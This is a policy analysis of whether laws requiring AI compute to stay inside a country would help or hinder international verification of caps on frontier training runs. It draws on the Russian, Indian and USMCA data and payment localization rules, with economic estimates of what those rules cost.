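# Would compute localization help or hinder international verification of frontier training runs?

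## Compute localization and what a verifier needs from the host country

Compute localization is a legal requirement to carry out AI computation, here the training of the most capable AI models, inside a given territory. "Compute" means the specialised chips that train and run such models, and the data centres that house them. Data localization is an older, related requirement to store or process certain data inside a country. Governments want compute at home for several reasons, including security, investment and more control over the companies that use it.

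If two states agree not to train models above a certain size, each will want to check on the other, and much of that checking has to happen at data centres on some government's territory. A localization rule can change which government hosts those data centres and how much outsiders get to see.

### A training run as a physical object

A frontier training run is the months-long computation, on very large numbers of chips, that produces one of the most capable models of its time. Developers measure its size in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate was the one behind xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research group Epoch AI. The Nvidia H100, the chip commonly used as a yardstick, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically gets perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would need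 nearly five months for a run of Grok 4's size.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, through more chips, better chips and longer runs. Runs can't get much longer, because those of more than about nine months are uneconomical, and Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. Developers may then spread one run over several clusters, which would make it harder to apply any law that assumes a run takes place at one site.

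*Frontier training power draw* (Poleg) tracks an estimate that the largest single training run now draws over 100 megawatts. Whole sites draw much more. The cluster that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it as the largest. By the arithmetic above, a site like New Carlisle could repeat the Grok 4 run in about three weeks, so an inspector who visited once a quarter could miss the entire run.

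The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, argues that governments can oversee frontier training through compute because training needs huge amounts of it and the hardware is bulky enough to detect. States can also withhold chips, which can't be freely copied like code and data. Regulators can measure compute, and few companies have enough of it to matter. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes how the EU's AI Act already uses compute to set stricter requirements for models above a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

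Outsiders can learn a fair amount about data centres without the host country's consent. Researchers compile Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, from satellite images and building permits. States have intelligence services and better satellites. Arms controllers call such monitoring national technical means. But permits help only where the host publishes them. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is thin and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Seeing a building and its power lines also reveals little about what the chips are doing. From above, a data centre running a finished model for customers can look much like one training the next model.

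### Where the compute stands today

In May 2025, the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China held 15%, according to Epoch AI's count of known clusters. The newest figures, from October 2026, are based on customs records instead. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 72% of the AI compute that has reached users since 2022 to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18% to all other countries. The two methods measure different things, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not evidence that China's share fell.

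The American share of new compute has kept rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the customs estimate. The article also puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, well above its share by performance, because China relies more on weaker chips. Analysts therefore convert different chips into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100. A treaty that capped the number of chips would constrain China more, relative to its real capacity, than one that capped H100-equivalents.

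Smuggling makes the Chinese figure even less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total, had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The largest sites are spread even more unevenly between countries. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China has three of the sixty or so largest, counting those under construction in July 2026. Together the sixty have computing power equal to about 27% of the AI compute then in use, so a verifier who watched only these sites would miss most of the world's chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

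### Three kinds of localization rule

Laws that fix where computation happens have quite different purposes. The three names used below to distinguish them were coined for this report and are not legal terms.

A *retention rule* requires a state's own developers to keep their compute at home or with allies. The state fears losing the chips, the finished model, or its control over the company. United States rules on where American AI compute may be located are retention rules.

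A *market-access rule* requires companies to train or host models in a country if they want to sell there. It mostly affects foreign companies, which must build or rent computing capacity locally.

A *declared-site rule* is a treaty rule that confines an activity to listed sites which other parties may check. Some proposed AI treaties would apply such a rule to large training runs. The drafters would have to define a single site. Under Epoch AI's working definition, buildings belong to the same site if they share a hardware owner or operator and are generally less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. A training run spread over two cities would therefore count as using two sites.

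The declared-site rule is the only one of the three that gives a foreign verifier any rights. Retention and market-access rules serve the state that makes them, and any effect they have on verification is incidental.

Localization rules also cost money, because they push developers away from the sites they would have chosen. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres and found that speed matters most. A year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, and a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a year sooner. A rule that sends a developer to a country with slow grid connections is therefore expensive to obey. The developer then has a strong reason to look for a way round the rule, and the easiest is often remote access, in which a customer in one country uses chips in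 another over a network. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cluster's location does not determine who uses it.

### Territory and headquarters

A state has two main grounds for giving orders about a data centre, and *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains the law behind them. If the machines are on its soil, the state can invoke the territorial principle, under which it may claim jurisdiction over conduct within its borders. The other ground is that the company has its headquarters there, since the nationality principle allows a state to claim jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

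Suppose a developer called Alder has its headquarters in state A and trains its next model in state B, in a data centre that a company from B operates. A is then the home state and B the host state. A and B have also signed an agreement with state C that caps the size of training runs, and C wants to check that Alder stays under the cap. That makes C the verifier, a role that an international body could also fill. With nothing in the agreement about inspections, the powers fall out roughly like this:

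| Power | State A (home) | State B (host) | State C (verifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid Alder to train abroad | Yes | No | No |
| Demand Alder's training records | Yes, even if they sit in B | Yes, from staff and servers in B | No |
| Enter the data centre | With B's consent | Yes | With B's consent |
| Cut the power or seize the chips | No | Yes | No |
| Watch the site by satellite | Yes | Yes | Yes |

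A "yes" in the table is a legal claim that may not work in practice. For example, if A orders Alder to send its records home and B's secrecy law forbids the transfer, Alder must break one law or the other. Richardson and colleagues stress that several governments may claim the same data centre, and that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, similarly conclude from industrial data that neither a company's headquarters in a country nor work on its territory establishes government control by itself. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while work on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory.

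If the data centre's operator is also from A, then A gains a second source, the operator's records of who rented which chips and for how long. This case is closer to real life because most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much of the world's compute American law could reach. They collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and weighted them by investment as a proxy for computing power. By that measure, American companies operated 48% of the total and confirmed domestic operators 11%, while the researchers could identify no operator for 36%. Assuming that 54% of world compute is on American soil, they added 48% of the other 46% and estimated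 that about 76% is within possible reach of American law. The data end in 2024 and the method is crude. Replacing the 54% with Epoch's newer figure of 72% gives about 85%, which is probably too high because over a third of the remaining compute is in China. On either estimate, a country that builds data centres for the sake of sovereignty may find that a foreign government still has legal power over the company that runs them.

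In the Alder example, a retention rule would bring the run home to A, which would then have both the territory and the headquarters, and B would no longer be involved. C would have fewer places to watch, but it could no longer ask B for access, and B might have admitted inspectors for its own reasons, such as trade or an alliance. Whether C is better off depends almost entirely on how willing A is to admit inspectors.

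### Oversight at home and verification from abroad

National oversight means a state checking companies under its own law. It depends on supervisory access, which is a regulator's legal and practical ability to see the records or equipment it supervises. International verification means a foreign party checking that a state or its companies are keeping an agreement.

Good domestic oversight is not enough for international verification. B's inspectors may know everything about Alder's run, but C learns only what B chooses to pass on, and B may be the party C doubts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says of developers that self-reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight and verification". The same reasoning applies to governments, whose reports about their own industry are also self-reports. A regulator also enforces domestic law, which may contain no cap, and secrecy rules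 may stop it from sharing what it finds. It may have no authority over its own government's military training runs.

Under one scheme in the Board's brief, a developer would notify either its host government or a designated international body before a large run, and the compute provider would confirm the notice before releasing the chips. The choice of recipient matters because a notice to B's government is enough for B's regulator but gives C no information unless B forwards it.

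Oversight still helps. Bernabei and colleagues expect technical checks on chips to appear first at national level, with an international body perhaps later confirming that developers use compute as they say they do. A regulator that has made companies keep proper logs has created the records a verifier would ask for. To use them, C would need several things from B:

- entry to the site, for inspectors or for instruments that stay behind;
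- permission for Alder and the operator to disclose records, whatever B's secrecy and data laws would otherwise forbid;
- enough detail about chips, power and dates to test the records against the hardware;
- help in ruling out other sites, which B can offer only for its own territory.

The last of these is the hardest to get. The Board warns that developers can escape location-based checks by renting data centre capacity in another jurisdiction, so C needs similar help from every state with a lot of compute. B also has a legitimate reason to refuse, because even basic facts such as location and capacity can reveal strategic secrets.

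Rules on the location of frontier training are recent, and much of the evidence has to come from older rules on data, payments and audit papers, and from arms treaties. Three questions apply to each case:

- Did the home regulator, meaning the regulator of the state that made the rule, gain access? Machines can move without this happening, for instance when a foreign operator still holds the records, or when the regulator could already demand them through the company's headquarters.
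- Did outsiders lose access or gain it? Outsiders include foreign regulators as well as treaty inspectors, and a right on paper counts for little if nobody can use it.
- Who profited? A rule that forces customers to buy locally is worth money to local providers whatever it does for security. Governments suspect one another of exactly this. Bernabei and colleagues cite France's AI Commission, which said that the American executive order of 2023 on AI would help in "reinforcing American dominance".

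## Personal data laws: what localization cost and what it gave the state

Governments have been telling companies where to keep personal data for much longer than where to train AI models. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) cites a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions that had laws by 2024 that restrict or complicate sending personal data abroad. Many of these laws only set conditions on a transfer, such as the customer's consent. Russia has gone further, and since 2015 has enforced a rule that companies must keep its citizens' personal data in Russia. Foreign companies must also comply as a condition of access to the Russian market.

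### What the Russian law requires

The Russian parliament adopted the localization requirement in July 2014 as Federal Law 242-FZ, which amended the 2006 law on personal data and took effect on 1 September 2015. A company that collected Russian citizens' personal data had to record, organise, store, update and retrieve it using databases in Russia. The advisory firm B1 lists the exceptions in *New rules regarding the localization of personal data of Russian citizens* (2025): processing under international agreements or other legislation, court proceedings, the work of state bodies, and journalism.

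The statute doesn't specify whether it applies to companies outside Russia. Guidance from Roskomnadzor, the communications and media regulator, suggests that it does if a company deliberately directs its business at Russia, according to the law firm Gorodissky. Companies must also tell Roskomnadzor where their servers are, and the web addresses of those that disobey can go on a register that leads to blocking, according to *Federal Law No. 242-FZ*, an entry in Stanford's WILMAP database of internet law.

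The rule originally required only that companies record the data in Russia "initially", as the law firm Morgan Lewis puts it. They could then send a copy abroad. Industry had some influence on how officials interpreted the rule. *Russia's new personal data localization regulations* (Savelyev, 2015) was written by an IBM lawyer who helped develop some of the regulators' interpretations.

An amendment that took effect on 1 July 2025 may have ended companies' freedom to keep a second copy of personal data abroad. The old text required companies to use databases in Russia, while the new one forbids them to use databases outside Russia when they collect the data. Lawyers had always accepted that a company could hold the data abroad once it had stored them in Russia. B1, writing in March 2025 before any official interpretation, was unsure whether the new wording still allowed this. The new text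 also drops the word "operator", so it probably binds contractors who process data for someone else.

The difference between the two versions matters to other countries. If a company keeps one copy of the data in Russia and another in Ireland, an Irish regulator can still demand the Irish copy. If Russia forbids the second copy, the regulator has to ask the Russian government for the data.

### LinkedIn, and the companies that paid fines

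Roskomnadzor first made an example of LinkedIn, which had over 6 million registered users in Russia. On 4 August 2016 Moscow's Tagansky court approved the regulator's request to add the site to the register of infringers, and a higher court upheld the decision on 10 November (*Moscow Court Upholds Decision to Ban LinkedIn in Russia*, The Moscow Times, 2016). A week later Roskomnadzor ordered the site blocked. *Russia starts blocking LinkedIn website after court ruling* (Tsvetkova and Osborn, 2016) describes LinkedIn as the first major social network that Russia blocked.

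LinkedIn's defence depended on which company held the data. Its lawyer argued that LinkedIn Ireland, not the American parent that Roskomnadzor had pursued, was responsible for users outside the United States, as TASS reported in *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn* (2016). The court rejected this argument. A commentary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2016) notes that many people had thought the law unenforceable, and many observers believed Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to gain leverage with other companies.

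Most of the others that refused have faced only fines. When Roskomnadzor brought charges against Apple, Google, Twitch, Pinterest, Airbnb and others in May 2022, the fine was 1 to 6 million roubles for a first offence and up to 18 million, then about €250,000, for a repeat offence, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Airbnb, Apple, Google, Pinterest, Twitch face fines in Russia* (2022). Google had paid 3 million in 2021. A Russian court then fined it 15 million for "repeated refusal", as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *Russian court fines Google 15M rubles*. In November 2023 Airbnb and Spotify received fines of 6 million each and the parcel company UPS 3 million, $163,200 in total, according to RFE/RL's *Several International Firms Fined For Refusing To Localize Russian Client Data*.

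The cases continued in August 2026, when the Tagansky court fined Google 3.8 million roubles, back within the range for a first offence. On the same day it fined Microsoft and the Cypriot operator of CrushOn AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, 3.5 million each, according to RIA Novosti's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026). A Chinese company, the operator of the marketplace Poizon, was fined 1 million that week, as Prime reported in *Суд утвердил штраф оператору Poizon за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026).

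Fines this small can't make a company of Google's size comply. Blocking its services can, but Russia had rarely blocked companies over data storage. Global Voices reported in *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021) that only a few companies had faced palpable sanctions by then.

Roskomnadzor claims much wider compliance than the court cases suggest. In 2021 it said that about 600 foreign technology companies with offices in Russia had moved their data, and reports named Apple, Samsung and Booking.com among them. Two years later Roskomnadzor's figure was still about 600, and the Russian news site www1.ru (2023) listed Apple, Microsoft, Samsung and LG among the companies. Yet Roskomnadzor had charged Apple between the two reports, and Microsoft's fine came three years after it appeared on the list. The companies may have changed their practice or complied for only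 some services. Roskomnadzor also has an interest in reporting a high number.

The regulator referred to companies *with offices in Russia*, which suggests that companies complied because they had local staff and assets to lose. Russia requires a local presence under a separate rule. In October 2026 the same court fined Google 10 million roubles for operating without registering with Roskomnadzor or opening a branch, according to Interfax's *Google оштрафована на 10 млн рублей за нарушение законодательства РФ* (2026). That is more than twice what Google had to pay in August for keeping the data abroad.

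### Storage at home and access to the data

Storing data in Russia puts the servers and their staff within the state's reach. To read the data, officials also need a law that requires the company to hand it over, and usually some equipment. Russia has imposed both requirements through other laws. Its SORM programme requires companies to install surveillance tools, and Freedom House reports that Russia raised the fines for those that had not yet done so.

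Access can fail even with all this in place. In June 2023 a Moscow court fined Yandex, then Russia's largest technology company, 2 million roubles for repeatedly refusing to give user data to the Federal Security Service, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fines Tech Giant Yandex 2M Rubles* (2023). Yandex had already paid 400,000 roubles on similar charges in 2022. It argued that Western sanctions had kept it from buying and installing the necessary foreign equipment. The service did not get what it asked for, even though Yandex was a Russian company with its headquarters in Moscow.

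There is little public evidence on whether Russian agencies have used the data that foreign companies moved. They gained no stored data from LinkedIn, which kept its servers abroad and lost its Russian audience. Roskomnadzor's clearest gains were a requirement that companies report where their servers are, a legal ground for blocking, and a threat to use in negotiations. Critics of localization suspect that surveillance is the larger benefit to the state. Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and colleagues (2014), in *The Costs of Data Localisation*, argue that such laws do little against foreign spying and make it easier for a government to watch its own citizens.

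The same paper has a table of what seven jurisdictions had enacted or proposed by 2014, which lists localization and government access separately. China's and Indonesia's measures required localization but had no rule on government access. Brazil's had a rule on government access but did not require localization. Some states have since legislated for access alone. New Zealand lets companies keep business records abroad if the records remain intact and accessible. The EU forbids its members to localize non-personal data but requires companies to make it available to national authorities. Both examples come from *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (OECD/WTO, 2025). A regulator that only needs to see the records can therefore require access instead of localization, provided that the company is within reach of its courts.

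### What the simulations assume and find

Most estimates of the cost of localization come from computable general equilibrium models, which are large sets of equations describing what industries buy from one another and what countries trade. Economists raise certain costs in the model, solve for the new equilibrium prices and output, and compare the result with the original.

Bauer and colleagues produced an early and much-quoted example for ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels. They began with an index of regulatory burdens on data and worked out how much each burden would raise costs in every industry, given how many data services the industry buys. In telecommunications, data-related inputs make up 31% of the total, and in business and financial services 5 to 7%. They then added a trade barrier, based on how much more a data centre costs to run in one country than in another, and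 lower returns on investment and research. The model turned these changes into losses of GDP:

| Jurisdiction | Localization in the 2014 package? | Loss from the package | Loss with localization of all sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| China | Yes | 1.1% | Already included |
| EU | No | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| India | Partial | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Indonesia | Yes | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| South Korea | Partial | 0.4% | 1.1% |
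| Vietnam | Yes | 1.7% | Already included |

The headline range of 0.1% to 1.7% includes the effects of privacy rules such as consent and breach notification, so it doesn't measure the cost of localization alone. The EU's package had no localization requirement, so its entire 0.4% loss comes from those other rules. The gap between the two columns of losses is a better guide to the cost of localization, and it is 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points for Brazil, the EU, India and South Korea.

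*Data Localisation in Russia*, by Bauer, Lee-Makiyama and van der Marel, applied the same method to Russia shortly before the law took effect. It estimated a loss of 0.27% of GDP and a fall in investment of about 1.4%. It gives the GDP loss as 286 billion roubles in one place and 203 billion in another, so the percentage is the figure to use. More importantly, it assumed that every company would comply. A company that pays a fine every year or two and leaves its servers where they are does not bear the costs the model estimates, and neither do its customers.

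Simulating a law in advance can show how a given cost would spread. For example, manufacturers may suffer more than the technology sector because they buy from so many data-using services. But the cost is an input to the model, and the simulation can't show whether the authorities will enforce the law, how companies will get around it, or whether the predicted loss occurred. The loss predicted for Brazil could not have occurred, because the legislature withdrew the localization clause.

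Companies that sell cloud and internet services across borders benefit from high estimates of what localization costs, and some of them pay for research. A later ECIPE paper, *Unleashing Internal Data Flows in the EU*, acknowledges support from the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. It estimates that full localization by every member state would cost the EU 0.37% of GDP. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), another trade association, modelled a moderate tightening of data rules and put the cost at about 1% of EU GDP a year. Most of the people who commission such models already oppose the rules, so an estimate from a body without that interest deserves more weight. This doesn't show that any of the numbers are wrong, or who paid for the 2014 paper.

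The OECD/WTO study comes closest. Its economists surveyed businesses in 2022, received 85 full responses from 32 economies, and combined the answers with trade statistics in the WTO's own model. They also added something that the ECIPE model lacked. Rules on data can raise sales, because people are readier to deal with a foreign company if they trust the law to protect them. Each scenario therefore changes both the cost of trading and customers' willingness to pay:

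| Scenario for all countries | Trade costs | Willingness to pay | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all data-flow rules | −2.31% | −3.35% | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Adopt safeguards but let data flow | −1.54% | +1.50% | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Restrict flows between rival blocs | +1.40% | −0.79% | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| Restrict all flows | +6.90% | −3.46% | −8.45% | −4.53% |

In the model, the world would lose 4.5% of GDP from restricting all flows and nearly 1% from abolishing every rule. Only the regimes in between, which let data leave under safeguards, are assumed to create trust. If the EU dropped its rules, trade would become cheaper, but the loss of customer confidence would outweigh the savings. If it required official permission for each transfer, trade would become more expensive and the trust would disappear as well. Restriction therefore does much more harm, because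 higher costs and lost trust both reduce GDP.

The estimated loss from abolishing the rules is less reliable than the estimated loss from full restriction. It depends on the trust effect, which was estimated by asking companies how much safeguards might increase their sales. About 55% thought sales could increase, and a third didn't know. If the trust effect were much smaller, abolition would probably produce a gain, whereas full restriction would produce a loss from higher trade costs alone. The economists warn readers to use the figures for relative size, not as measurements of current law. A briefing by the American think tank ITIF repeats the figures but adds no independent estimate.

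The study also simulated localization on its own and found that the cost depended heavily on the type of rule. Companies expected a duty to store a copy locally to add 16% to their data-management costs. Those costs are a small part of most budgets, so world GDP would hardly change if every country imposed such a duty. (The summary reports a fall of less than 0.1% and the detailed results a rise of 0.04%, partly because some countries would be relaxing stricter rules.) If the rule also bans sending the data abroad, the expected increase is about 55%. Such a ban would cost 0.56% of world GDP if it covered only finance, telecommunications and information technology, and 4.63% if it covered all sectors. By this reckoning, Russia's original rule was of the cheaper type, though the 2025 wording may have moved it closer to a ban.

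### Whether data centres followed the laws

Supporters of localization often expect it to bring investment in local data centres. The trade models are poorly suited to testing this, and OECD/WTO acknowledges that its model omits the economies of scale that such an industrial policy might depend on. Kässi and Lehdonvirta instead looked at where companies built data centres.

The study covers data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and grades each country's law on personal-data transfers from 0, for no rules, to 6, for official approval of every transfer. A language model did the grading, and it agreed with a human reviewer on all 20 laws in a random check. The EU is at level 4, Russia at 5 and China at 6. By 2024, 71 countries had reached level 4 or higher. The study aligns these countries by the year they reached that level and compares the change in their openings with the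 change over the same years in countries that had not yet tightened their laws or never did.

On average, a country that tightened its law gained 0.68 extra data centres a year, or 21% more than before. The standard error is 0.97, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative. The result is clearer for countries whose industries sell close to the final consumer and therefore handle more personal data. They gained about 1.3 centres a year, a rise of a third. The richer half of countries gained about one a year, with weaker statistical support, and the poorer half gained nothing.

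Several checks suggest that the laws caused the increase. Openings were not already rising faster in these countries beforehand, and neighbouring countries did not lose any. A general push to attract data centres should also have brought in more cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data, but there was no such increase. However, the paper tests six subgroups, and the consumer-facing result is no longer significant after a correction for this (p = 0.18). Capping the most extreme values makes it strongly significant again (p = 0.001). An effect in some countries is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it rests on fairly few cases.

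The paper also explains how a country can gain data centres while its companies do less computing. Suppose that a unit of computing costs *p*<sub>R</sub> abroad and *p*<sub>L</sub> at home, and that the law forces a share *ω* of the work to stay at home. The average price is then

*p* = *p*<sub>R</sub> + *ω*(*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>).

If a unit of computing costs 1.00 abroad and 1.30 at home, and the law requires companies to do 40% of their computing at home, the average price is 1.12. If companies cut their computing by about 2% for each 1% rise in price, total computing falls by a fifth, while domestic computing rises from nothing to almost a third of the old total. Domestic data centre builders gain business, and their customers pay more for computing. Where computing is already cheaper at home, the law changes nothing.

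So the claim that localization builds local capacity has some support in rich and consumer-facing economies but little in poor ones. The study also doesn't measure control, because it counts buildings on a country's territory regardless of who owns them. An American cloud company's new site counts as much as a domestic firm's. The buildings also may not contain the chips that matter for AI. Kässi and Lehdonvirta point out that frontier training needs specialised hardware that is concentrated in a few places and sometimes under export controls. Data rules can therefore bring ordinary computing into a country while leaving it as dependent as before on foreign frontier compute.

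### Which costs carry over to training runs

The largest losses in the simulations arise because banks, shops and factories all pay more to handle data in millions of ordinary transactions. A rule on frontier training would bind only a handful of developers, so those economy-wide percentages don't carry over, but the higher price of computing at home would still apply. A bank can keep 40% of its work at home and send the rest abroad, while a developer under a retention rule must do the whole run at home, so in the example above its costs would rise by 30% instead of 12%. A developer whose home country is already the cheapest place to train would pay nothing extra.

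Whether localization forces duplication depends on who makes the rule. Every country has citizens who produce personal data, so a hundred storage laws can require a hundred sets of servers. A training run needs only one site or a few, and a single state's retention rule creates no duplicates. But if several large markets each required local training as a condition of access, a developer would have to repeat an extremely expensive computation in each of them or abandon some of the markets. Requiring developers to host the finished model locally would be far cheaper, because they can copy a model just as they copy data.

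Distance from users matters much less for training, because no customer is waiting for a response while a model trains. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested only whether data centres moved to neighbouring countries. They considered longer moves unlikely because a signal between continents typically takes more than 80 to 100 milliseconds, which is too slow for many online services, compared with less than 20 within a region. A developer who dislikes one country's rule can look for a training site on another continent, so the lack of displacement in their data doesn't show that training would stay put.

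A cheap rule that only requires keeping a local copy has no equivalent for chips, but it could work for the records of a training run. A government that mainly wants oversight could require its developers to keep a copy of their training logs at home, wherever the run takes place. This would cost far less than moving the run, and the original logs would stay in the host state, where a foreign verifier could still ask for them. But the home regulator couldn't check its copy against the machines without the host's consent.

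## Payment data: India's storage rule and North America's access rule

Financial supervisors often need records that a foreign company keeps on servers in another country, much as an AI regulator would if its country's developers trained models abroad. In 2018 India ordered payment companies to store their records in India. The United States first reserved the right to issue similar orders, then agreed with Canada and Mexico not to use it as long as its regulators could access the records where they were stored.

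### India's directive of April 2018

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, also regulates payment systems such as card networks. Its directive *Storage of Payment System Data* (6 April 2018) ordered payment companies to keep all their payment data only in India, including the full end-to-end details of each transaction. If one leg of a transaction was foreign, they could also keep the data on that leg abroad. The bank's stated reason was supervision. Some companies were not storing their data in India, and the bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to whatever they and their contractors held.

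Companies had six months to move the data and until 15 October 2018 to report that they had done so. By 31 December, they had to submit a board-approved audit report. The auditor had to be approved by CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency.

Companies kept asking what the directive meant, so the bank published answers, also under the title *Storage of Payment System Data*. The law firm AZB & Partners' *RBI Clarification on the circular on storage of payment system data* (2019) dates them to 26 June 2019, eight months after the deadline. Companies could process payments abroad if they stored the records in India and deleted the foreign copy within 24 hours or one business day, whichever came first.

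The answers also allow foreign regulators to see the data, depending on the nature and origin of the transaction, but only with the Reserve Bank's approval. As with a Russian ban on second copies, they can't bypass the government, because no foreign copy of a purely Indian payment should exist for more than a day. This probably matters little, because few foreign regulators are interested in domestic Indian payments. But foreign governments may want the records of a frontier training run more than the home regulator does.

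### The bans on new customers

The Reserve Bank waited two and a half years after the deadline before it publicly punished a card network. *RBI takes supervisory action on Card Networks* (2021) barred American Express and Diners Club from taking on new customers in India. The Reserve Bank of India (2021) then imposed the same ban on Mastercard, noting that the company had been given considerable time and "adequate opportunities". Existing customers could keep using their cards.

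| Network | Ban ordered | In force from | Lifted | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diners Club | 23 April 2021 | 1 May 2021 | 9 November 2021 | About 6 months |
| Mastercard | 14 July 2021 | 22 July 2021 | 16 June 2022 | About 11 months |
| American Express | 23 April 2021 | 1 May 2021 | 24 August 2022 | About 16 months |

These bans were far more effective than Russia's small fines. A company could keep its existing customers but missed out on new ones every month it delayed, and all three networks eventually complied. American Express had 1.559 million credit cards in India in February 2021, according to *RBI restricts American Express, Diners Club from on-boarding new customers* (2021), and it could not sign up new customers there for sixteen months.

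It is much less clear what the Reserve Bank gained as a supervisor. In *RBI lifts the business restrictions imposed on Diners Club International Ltd* (2021), it cited "satisfactory compliance" with the directive, and it used the same words in its notices on Mastercard in June 2022 and American Express in August 2022. This shows that the companies had moved the data to the bank's satisfaction. The notices contain no mention of an investigation that local storage made possible, or of a request that a company had refused while the data were abroad. The bank also gave no figure for the cost of the rule.

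Indian card networks may have profited, since banks could not issue Mastercards to new customers for almost a year. But the bans did not cover Visa, which is also American, so banks did not have to switch to an Indian network. Settling the question would require the number of new cards issued on each network before, during and after the bans, which the notices do not give.

### Why the United States kept finance out of its own ban

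The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) between the United States and eleven other countries would have been the first American trade agreement to ban localization rules across the economy, but the ban excluded finance. The Congressional Research Service's *TPP Financial Services Data Flows* explains that the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator had argued for the exclusion. They wanted to be able to impose localization later, because American regulators had sometimes been unable to get the data they needed during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

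Treasury Secretary Jack Lew told the House Financial Services Committee in March 2016 that regulators had not got timely access to information from "a major institution", and that the lack of access had interfered with managing the crisis and winding up the firm. Lew did not name the institution, but ITIF's *Financial Data Does Not Need or Deserve Special Treatment in Trade Agreements* (2016) traces the concern to the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

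Lew did not extend this argument to electronic payments. He told the committee that localization there was "no more than an excuse to put a server farm in your country", create jobs or raise the costs of foreign competitors. Two years later, India justified localizing payment data by citing supervisory access, the reason Lew had accepted for the rest of finance.

ITIF, which campaigns against localization, thought the exclusion unnecessary. It argued that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, had already dealt with the Lehman problem. The TPP also had a "prudential exception", which let governments break its other rules to protect the financial system, so regulators could still order a failing firm to store its data locally. ITIF also warned that countries such as China, India and Russia would use the American exclusion as a pretext for their own rules.

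The argument from the prudential exception is weaker than it looks, because permission to order a failing firm's data home is of little use once regulators can't reach the data. Dodd-Frank is better because it can impose duties on firms in advance, but an American law can't require a foreign government to let the data leave its country.

Congress had already told the administration to seek a ban on forced localization in all sectors, and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the issue settled before any vote on the TPP. On 25 May 2016 Lew proposed a compromise for future agreements. It would prohibit localization wherever regulators could access data stored abroad, and would require them to consult a company before ordering it to move its data. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury and the US trade office reportedly consulted JPMorgan, Citigroup, Liberty Mutual and MetLife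 on the draft. Localization rules cost such firms money, so the firms also stood to benefit from the access rule.

ITIF's *The TPP's Financial Data Carve Out* (2016) describes a plan to apply the compromise through a separate agreement on services, because nobody wanted to reopen the TPP. The United States left the TPP in January 2017, and the services agreement was never finished. The compromise survived in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in July 2020. Its predecessor, NAFTA, had no specific rule on where companies put their computers, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The USMCA impact on the financial services sector*.

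### What article 17.18 requires

The rule is in article 17.18, which the International Trade Administration's *Financial Services* (2023) reproduces. A member may not require another member's financial companies to use or locate computers on its territory as a condition of doing business there, "so long as" its financial regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the information on the companies' computers abroad. A footnote extends this access to computers that belong to outside suppliers, such as cloud companies.

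If access fails, the regulator must, "to the extent practicable", give the company a reasonable opportunity to restore it before ordering a move. Under a second footnote, the regulator may order the move either to its own territory or to any other jurisdiction where it has access. A Mexican regulator that lost access to records in one country could therefore accept a move to another country instead of requiring one to Mexico.

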